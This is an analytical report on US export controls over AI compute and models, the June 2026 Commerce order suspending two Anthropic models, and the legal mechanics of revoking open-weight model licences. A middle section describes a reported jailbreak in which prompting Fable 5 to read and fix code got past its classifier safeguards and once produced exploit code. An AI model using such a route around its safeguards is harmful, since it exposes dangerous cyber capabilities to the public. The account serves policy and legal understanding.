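Section 744.24 depends on what the supplier or operator knows, and BIS has made it hard to claim ignorance. A company that sells chips to a foreign data centre must be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

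These checks must go further than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Sellers must find out whether people or companies in China or another covered country own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS's reason, quoted in National Law Review, is to stop companies escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Without these checks, a Chinese group could sell 60 per cent of its cloud subsidiary to a friendly investor in Dubai and keep control through a contract. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, in which case the subsidiary would still be a covered customer.

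The rule also extends to companies that serve covered ones. BIS counts a data centre as providing computing power "for" a Chinese company if the data centre's direct customer trains models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. For example, a startup in Singapore that rents 2,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to its chatbot worldwide may have Chinese companies among its subscribers. The operator in Norway would then have to work out how much of the startup's computing power is for those subscribers, which it probably could not do without the startup's usage records.

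Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a seller who ships covered chips without needing a licence must tell the buyer that serving covered companies above the threshold will require one, and that the buyer would have to apply for it. BIS can later use a written notice as evidence that the operator knew of the requirement.

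### Commercial recommender systems

Data centres do not need a licence for computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users, like the software that picks the next video in a social media feed. BIS believes these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must report to BIS the customer's name, how much TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier has made.

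The word "exclusively" makes the exception narrow. Any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 H100s in Europe to decide which shoes to show each visitor, but would lose the exception if it also used them to write the product descriptions. An operator would find that change difficult to detect, because the same chips can do either job.

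Katten also notes that the exception itself has no time limit, although BIS wrote in the rule's explanatory preamble that operators already serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The regulation should normally prevail over its preamble, but Katten still advises operators to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Ninety days for existing operators

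Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. Under the EAR's general timetable, BIS can take up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and some delays do not count towards that limit. An operator that spent December studying its customer list before applying could therefore miss the deadline even if BIS kept to its schedule.

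It is unclear what happens to an operator that misses the deadline. Section 744.24 requires licences for exports, reexports and transfers. The games company's landlord in Norway makes a transfer when it crosses the threshold in 2027, but an operator that has served a Chinese tenant with 1,000 H100s since 2025 isn't exporting anything or changing any use. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition from which the licence would release such an operator. On the narrow view, an operator that carries on without a licence breaks no rule and only risks the "future export restrictions" that BIS threatens. BIS could reply that the text uses the word "must" and that a deadline without an obligation would be pointless. If BIS wants to impose a penalty, the narrow view seems stronger, because the only consequence BIS attached to the deadline concerns future exports.

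In practice the operator would soon be affected either way, because the licence requirement applies to any covered item going to a data centre that "is providing" computing power above the threshold. A supplier that knows about the Chinese tenant therefore needs a licence to send even one replacement chip, and the same may be true of some software. The operator could run its installed chips but couldn't lawfully repair or expand the data centre with new American chips unless BIS agreed.

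The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also threatened measures that go beyond individual data centres. It says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. The foreign companies involved could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export prohibitions. BIS would thus use older tools to enforce the new one.

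BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use. An operator in Malaysia that decided to sell its servers rather than drop its Chinese tenant would need a licence for the sale, unless it reported the transaction and the buyer was American or had an American parent.

### Whether the 2023 rule already covered remote use

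BIS also holds that some of these arrangements were unlawful long before November 2026. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Many people understood this requirement, now in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, to cover only deliveries to such companies. BIS now says it "is not, and has never been limited only to" such deliveries. On this reading, chips sent to a data centre in Malaysia were also "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them through someone else or had remote use of more than half of the site's total computing power.

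The test differs from the one in section 744.24, and a data centre can fail either one while passing the other. The operator in Norway that rents 800 of its 4,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned tenant exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, but the tenant uses only a fifth of the site. A small data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to the same tenant provides about 9,500,000 TPP, which is below the new threshold. But the tenant uses 60 per cent of the computing power, so BIS would say the chips needed a licence in the first place.

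In support of its reading, BIS can argue that "for" is broader than "to", since a person can buy something for somebody who never takes delivery of it. The reading is also compatible, at least on paper, with BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Even if the rental is not an export, the shipment of chips to Malaysia is, and BIS can ask for whom the exporter shipped them.

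One objection is that nobody could have found the test in the 2023 rule, and another is that BIS's own conduct pointed the other way. The 50 per cent figure comes from the preamble BIS published three years later. Companies had the agency's 2009 opinion, which, according to the law firm Wiley, meant that US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access before the new rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the 2023 requirement as an end-user control, and its account of BIS's May 2026 guidance concerns Chinese subsidiaries abroad, not remote customers. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had rented chips in South-East Asia on a large scale. National Law Review mocks the new position as a surprise for the companies concerned, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past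 data centres contestable.

BIS has the strongest case where an exporter knew in 2024 that a data centre was being built for a single Chinese company. Its case is much weaker where a tenant with a tenth of the chips grew until it had more than half, since the exporter could not have known that when it shipped. American courts also expect an agency to give fair notice of its requirements before penalising anyone, so an operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have a good argument against a penalty. BIS could still bring a case about the earliest of these shipments until late 2028, because the usual federal time limit for civil penalties is five years.

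BIS has told companies in violation of the 2023 requirement that they "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Disclosure can reduce a penalty, but a company that discloses would in practice be accepting BIS's reading. Disclosing would also make General Prohibition 10 relevant to the chips the company is still using. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

### BIS's authority over remote access

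The dispute over applying the rule to chips already installed is partly about BIS's legal authority. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale reports that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. The bill had not passed when BIS issued the rule, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

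The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is fair for new shipments, since BIS has long required licences for goods that the exporter knows are going to a forbidden use. The change-of-use provision also has some basis in the statute, which defines an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. A court would have to decide whether a chip in Norway has a new end use when the company sending it work has a parent in Shanghai. BIS's position is weakest for existing operators that have changed nothing, because applying the control to them comes closest to regulating a service that foreigners sell to other foreigners.

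BIS's support for the bill is only weak evidence that it lacks the power, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, and courts give little weight to bills that did not pass. The agency's old advice matters more, because people relied on it. According to Wiley, the rule "materially narrows" that advice but does not entirely overturn it, so a data centre that rents out ordinary processors, or advanced chips below the threshold, can still rely on it.

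An operator would struggle to get a court to hear these questions, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company could still try to argue that BIS had acted wholly outside its powers, or raise the point in its defence if BIS sought a penalty. For now, it is easier to submit a comment under docket number BIS-2026-0628, which is open. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main subjects for comments. The government may have been divided, as BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

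### Whether the May 2026 relief survives

In May 2026 BIS allowed "bona fide operators" to keep using certain chips "until further notice", after its guidance clarified that the chips had needed a licence. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention this relief. The rule could count as further notice for some operators, probably depending on which requirement they have failed to meet.

A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that bought 500 H100s in early 2026 and uses them itself can reasonably keep relying on the relief, because it is below the new threshold and its chips have exactly the problem that BIS addressed in May. A subsidiary that uses 2,000 H100s on its parent's behalf appears to be providing computing power to a covered company above the threshold. Relying on the relief would be risky for that subsidiary, because the relief is an informal promise about the consequences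 of one piece of guidance, and the regulation requires a licence by 17 February 2027.

An independent Malaysian operator whose main remote customer is Chinese has the least protection. BIS excused ongoing use only to the extent that its May guidance would have prohibited that use, and the guidance concerned chips delivered to Chinese-owned companies. If BIS is right about the 2023 rule, this operator's chips needed a licence for a different reason. Even a licence under section 744.24 might cover only the operator's future service and leave the original shipment unresolved, so the operator should ask BIS to address both in one application.

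## The June 2026 order that took two hosted models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, that under export law it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Most people could use these models only through Anthropic's servers. By about 10 p.m. that day, customers everywhere had lost access to both. The order came five months before BIS wrote its rule on rented chips.

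Anthropic had trained both models itself, and its customers used them under ordinary contracts, so nobody had obtained either model unlawfully. The order still shows how fast a government can withdraw permission to run a model when one company hosts it.

### The jailbreak report and the 90-minute deadline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests.

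Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

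Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company complied in less than five hours.

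The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly ended a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

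### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department acted through an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. BIS can send one without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about sales to particular Chinese customers, and that broader public rules often follow.

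The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter changing or ending it.

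On a Friday evening, Commerce imposed an export licence requirement on these models. Anthropic had never needed a licence for them before, so it had none, and it had no time to get one. The order was therefore not technically a revocation, but it had the same effect for a customer in Paris.

Americans lost access too, although Lutnick had not required a licence to serve them. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreigner here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions. The rules therefore treated a French engineer in Chicago the same as one in Lyon, and many of Anthropic's staff also counted as foreigners.

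An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Any foreigner the company failed to screen out could have put it in breach, so it switched both models off for everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to keep serving companies that could vouch for their users.

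### How access came back

Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex to a new letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 institutions, including government agencies. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Lutnick also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

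On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access from 1 July, though it was still negotiating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5. The company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick as saying the order was lifted because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

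Commerce had not published the criteria Anthropic needed to meet to get the order lifted. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked for those criteria on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Without published criteria, another developer can't tell which flaw would lead to a similar order or how to get it lifted.

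Some developers may prefer to cooperate rather than test the government's powers. On the day Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of government-approved partners. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share new models with the government before release, according to S&P Global (2026). The sharing scheme, set up by an executive order of 2 June, is officially voluntary.

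Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. A contract with Anthropic can't authorise what export law forbids, so the company also had to argue that the order was unlawful. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the court to block.

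### The dispute over whether the order was justified

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI chief, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said a trusted partner had shown that users could reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos through Fable 5, the consumer model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, which would explain why Commerce did not write to Anthropic's competitors. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those capabilities, so a flaw in them could matter more than the same flaw in a weaker model.

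Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its faults, which is routine defensive work. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a fault. When Anthropic repeated that test on eight other models, all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. The company also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every new release.

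An interested party ran these tests, but the government has not published any that contradict them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. If these critics are right, Amazon's report was weak evidence that the public could reach Mythos-level abilities. Fable 5 could still have been unsafe, since a small gap in the safeguards can be a reason to look for larger ones.

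The government's evidence is also hard to assess because officials described it in different ways. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, does that kind of work. Anthropic says that researchers from the same body tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but Commerce has not explained its reasoning.

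Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was challenging the label in court. Sacks said the export controls were unrelated to this dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by publicly presenting the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

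### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not rely on 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights.

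Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk of misuse by foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given reports of the models' hacking abilities. It finds no precedent for using that risk to justify controlling access by every foreigner in every country. A Canadian accountant who uses Fable 5 for spreadsheets has no obvious connection with Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The government could answer that Anthropic couldn't tell the accountant from a spy using a Canadian account, but that reasoning would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service.

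The dispute over section 4817 is mainly about procedure. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that, on their reading, the Act requires before the department can identify an emerging technology. Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need the interagency process that BIS uses for licences. That answer covers section 744.22(b), where BIS has long used such letters, but it doesn't show that Commerce could skip a step Congress attached to section 4817.

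### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both grounds allow Commerce to control exports, reexports and transfers, so the order was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something when its models answered a foreigner's question. The central objection is that Anthropic exported nothing, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or code, which suggests that using it isn't a release. BIS's old advice on remote computing suggests that use from abroad isn't an export either, since Mayer Brown reads that advice as applying to software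 in the cloud too.

Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, then giving access to the model resembles transferring it slowly. Harvard Law Review responds with the example of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code, yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation at scale may be much easier than reverse engineering. But distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for cutting off a person who asks ten questions a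 day.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a different legal argument for the government. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that helps someone build such software could therefore itself be an export, and no one disputes that the user receives it. This argument fits the government's worry about hacking much better, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal question would again depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

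Legal opinion was divided but leaned against the order. The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the authority plausible but doubted that remote use of a model is an export. After the letter was published, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The objection that remote use is not an export seems strong for ordinary use of a hosted model and much weaker for Anthropic employees who work with the weights directly, because they do receive the technology. BIS avoided the problem in its November rule on remote access by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, which had crossed a border or changed hands abroad.

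Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its supply, withdraw it from the market or recall it, without having to classify anything as an export. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider might therefore be able to answer the Commission's concerns before it had to withdraw anything, whereas Anthropic complained in June that the American letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The EU procedure would probably be slower than the American one, and a withdrawal would apply only to the EU market. The American order also cut off Europeans,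 and European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington.

### If somebody else had the weights

If an intruder had copied the weights of Mythos 5 on 10 June and run them on servers in another country, the order two days later would not have affected that copy, because the intruder's requests would not have gone through Anthropic's machines. Until Commerce restored access for the first institutions on 26 June, the intruder would have been one of the few people still using the model, while the companies that relied on it to find flaws in their software had no access to it.

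Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself, and copying them to a foreign server sends that technology abroad. An order limited to weights would have a firmer legal basis than one covering every conversation with the model. It would be most useful before a theft, when it could stop the developer from moving weights to a foreign data centre or giving them to foreign staff. Even then it would have a drawback, since some of those staff may be the researchers the company needs to fix the model's safeguards.

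If a model's weights were stolen, Commerce would need to act against somebody other than Anthropic. Lutnick addressed his licence requirement to the company, so it probably would not bind an intruder who had never received it. If BIS learned where the stolen weights were running, it could write to the firm renting out the chips, provided that firm was within its reach, or rely on the chip rules where they applied. General Prohibition 10 might cover anyone who knowingly used the stolen weights, but only if sending them abroad had broken a licence requirement. Section 744.22 would most easily cover an intruder working for a Chinese or Russian intelligence service, though such an intruder would probably be the least likely to comply.

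Unauthorised users of the hosted service still depend on the developer, which can close their accounts without taking the model away from everybody else. Outsiders reached Mythos in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. Closing accounts doesn't recover answers that outsiders have already saved. Someone who had collected enough of them in April could have used them to train their own model during the shutdown.

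## Ending a private licence to run model weights

A developer that publishes its weights can't cut off users' access the way Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a user breaks the rules, the developer has to rely on the licence it published with the weights and on a court's willingness to enforce it.

### From a broken term to an order to stop

Meta released its Llama 4 models as open weights in April 2025 under its own licence. Suppose a marketing agency in Ohio accepts the terms, downloads a model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the agency's own data. The agency uses the tuned model to write fake customer reviews, which Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids. It also publishes the model as "ReviewPro", with no attribution notice. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires that notice in every distributed copy, and requires the name of any distributed model built on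 Llama to begin with "Llama".

Meta's termination clause covers a breach of any term. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* quotes an earlier version, under which Meta "may terminate", so the agency keeps its licence until Meta decides to end it. The clause sets no notice period and gives no right to fix a breach, so Meta could still terminate if the agency renamed the model and stopped the reviews the next day. In practice, Meta would have to write to the agency, if only to be able to prove later that it had ended the licence. The licence ends automatically only if a user sues, claiming that Llama infringes their own intellectual property.

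After termination the agency must delete the Llama materials, which plainly include the original download, and stop using them. It is less clear whether this covers the tuned version, because Meta's licence lets users own their modifications, but the file still consists largely of Meta's weights, slightly altered. If the agency had trained an adapter, a small separate file that adjusts a model's behaviour, it could probably keep that, though the adapter is useless without the model.

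If the agency ignores the letter, Meta can ask the website hosting ReviewPro to remove it. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that removes material promptly after a notice of infringement is protected from liability. The agency can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless Meta sues. In March 2023, after somebody leaked the weights of the first LLaMA model, Meta used this procedure against a GitHub project whose script downloaded them. A takedown removes only the public copy, though, so the agency could keep writing reviews with the copy on its own machines.

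To stop that, Meta needs a court order called an injunction. American courts don't grant one automatically, even when the claimant proves infringement. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, the claimant must also show, among other things, that money would not be an adequate remedy.

### When a breach infringes copyright

Takedown notices require a claim of copyright infringement, and an injunction is easier to get with one. Infringement can also bring damages of up to $150,000 per work if it was wilful and the owner registered the work in time. A copyright owner can sue people who never agreed to its licence, whereas a claim for breach of contract works only against someone who accepted the terms, and usually brings compensation for losses the owner can prove. Meta gave the model away, so it would struggle to show what the fake reviews had cost it.

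Whether breaking a licence term infringes copyright depends first on whether the term was a condition of the permission or a separate promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen had licensed free software for controlling model railways on terms that required anyone distributing it to keep the attribution notices. A competitor copied files into its own product without them. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that keeping the notices was a condition, because the licence permitted copying "provided that" the user complied. Copying without the notices was therefore not permitted and could infringe. The parties later settled, with a payment to Jacobsen and an agreed injunction.

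*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result. Blizzard's terms for the game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play on a user's behalf. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court covering California, held that players who used bots had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright. A breach infringes only if it goes beyond the scope of the licence in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and cheating at a game involves neither.

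Meta's licence sends disputes to California courts, so *MDY* matters for the Ohio agency. Publishing ReviewPro without the notice is close to *Jacobsen*, because distribution is an exclusive right. Writing fake reviews is closer to using a bot, as in *MDY*, so a court would probably treat it only as a breach of contract, even though it is more harmful than omitting the notice.

A computer copies a program into working memory to run it, and the Ninth Circuit held in *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993) that this counts as copying under copyright law. Meta's licence permits that copying, but once Meta ends the licence, loading the weights to write another review is unlicensed copying, whatever the review contains. Meta therefore gains a great deal by sending the termination letter before it sues.

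### Licensed copies and sold copies

That argument fails if the agency owns its copy. US copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the further copies needed to run it, without anyone's permission. It also lets the owner resell the copy. A licensee who holds a copy but doesn't own it has neither right.

In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), an architecture firm had upgraded its AutoCAD design software and agreed to destroy the old discs, but sold them to Timothy Vernor, who offered them on eBay. The Ninth Circuit held that a user is a licensee if the copyright owner says it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk's terms met all three tests, so the firm had never owned the discs and Vernor could not resell them.

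Llama 4 fits two of these tests well, since Meta calls the grant a licence and forbids a long list of uses. Its restriction on transfer is weaker than Autodesk's, because users may pass on copies if they include the licence. Giving the weights away free doesn't help Meta either. In 2011 the same court found that people who received unsolicited promotional CDs in the post owned them, despite a label to the contrary. But a downloader asks for the file and clicks to accept the terms, so a court would more likely find a licence.

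The EU's Court of Justice reached a different result in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012). Oracle's customers had downloaded software and paid once for the right to use it indefinitely. The court called this a sale, so a customer could resell the software as long as it made its own copy unusable, and the buyer could lawfully run it. Someone who pays a single fee for permanent use of a model could try the same argument in Europe. The argument is weaker for Llama, because the download is free and the licence lasts only until Meta ends it. *UsedSoft* also rests on a directive about computer programs, and model weights may not count as a computer program.

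### What different licences allow

Developers have released weights under very different licences. The original Stable Diffusion image model came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence in 2022. Few developers use GPLv3, a long-established free software licence, for weights, but it has the most careful rules on curing a breach. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, used the very short, permissive MIT licence for its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, National Law Review reports.

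| Licence | What ends the permission | Chance to cure | Effect on people who got copies from the user in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's decision after any breach; automatic if the user brings an infringement claim over Llama | None stated | Not stated; they appear to hold their own licence from Meta |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No general termination clause; copyright grant is "irrevocable" | None stated | Bound by the same restrictions on use |
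| GPLv3 | Automatic on copying or modifying in breach | 30 days from a first notice | They keep their rights |
| MIT | No termination clause | None needed | They keep their rights |

The OpenRAIL licensor also reserves the right to restrict use in breach of the licence "remotely or otherwise". An ordinary weights file gives the licensor no way to use this power, even though it is on paper the strongest in the table. For example, the licensor can't cut off a user who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2022 and keeps it on an offline computer. The reservation might matter where the licensor also hosts the model or supplies software that contacts its servers, because the licensor could cite it if a user complained about being cut off. The licence doesn't explain how this power fits with an irrevocable grant, but a court could read the grant as never having covered the forbidden uses.

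Under GPLv3, a user who stops the violation regains permission provisionally at once, and permanently if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days. A user who receives a first notice keeps permission by correcting the violation within 30 days. These rules don't affect running the software, because GPLv3 lets anyone run a copy without accepting the licence. A GPLv3 licensor could stop the agency from distributing ReviewPro in breach of the terms but not from using it to write reviews.

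The MIT licence gives an owner almost no grounds for withdrawing permission, because its only condition is that copies carry the copyright and permission notices. Some lawyers argue that an owner can revoke a permission it gave for free, but users who built products in reliance on it would have a strong defence. If Z.ai regretted releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, it could put the next version under stricter terms, but a bank in Texas could keep running GLM-5.2.

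Meta has no such difficulty with the Ohio agency, but even its clause doesn't let it recall Llama 4 from a company that has kept to the terms. Meta's policy excludes companies based in the European Union from the licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. A German company that downloaded one to build its own product therefore never had a licence for Meta to end.

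### Whether weights have copyright at all

All of this assumes that somebody owns copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. American copyright law protects original works by human authors. People write the training code, choose the data and decide the settings, but an algorithm sets the weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory, holding that hard work is not enough without some creativity. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author.

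Developers can argue that copyright protects model weights. The US Copyright Act defines a computer program broadly, covering instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result. Courts also protect the machine-readable form of a program, which a compiler produces automatically. But a compiler translates something a person wrote, and weights are not a translation of any human text. A developer could instead rely on its creative choices in selecting the training data, though these would more naturally protect the dataset than the weights. In the United States, the argument against protecting the weights themselves seems stronger, but code and documentation supplied with them are ordinary copyright works.

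No American appeals court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. Meta would face this question early in a lawsuit, because the owner of a US work must apply to register it before suing, and the Copyright Office refuses material without a human author. British law is more favourable to developers. The 1988 copyright statute protects some computer-generated works and treats whoever made the arrangements for them as the author, although the government has consulted on removing this protection.

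If the weights have no copyright, a takedown notice has no proper basis and running the model after termination does not infringe copyright. The contract may still be enforceable, though. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. Meta could still sue the agency for breach of contract because the agency clicked to accept the licence. It would have a much weaker claim against someone who copied ReviewPro from another website without seeing any terms. Meta's licence treats use as acceptance, but if the law already lets anyone use the file, using it is poor evidence of agreeing to the licence.

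### Stolen weights as trade secrets

Developers of closed models have a better basis for a claim in trade secret law. US law protects information as a trade secret, even if it has no author, when its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The weights of a hosted model fit this description well, but published weights can't, because they aren't secret.

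An intruder who copies the weights is liable for taking them. Later holders are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the weights came from someone who had obtained them improperly. Suppose the intruder sells a copy to a Boston startup that believes the model is licensed and builds a medical transcription service on it. The startup does nothing unlawful at first. Once the developer sends it convincing evidence of the theft, it has reason to know, and further use is misappropriation. General Prohibition 10 also requires knowledge, so if the theft involved an export violation, one letter could put a holder at risk under both trade secret and export law.

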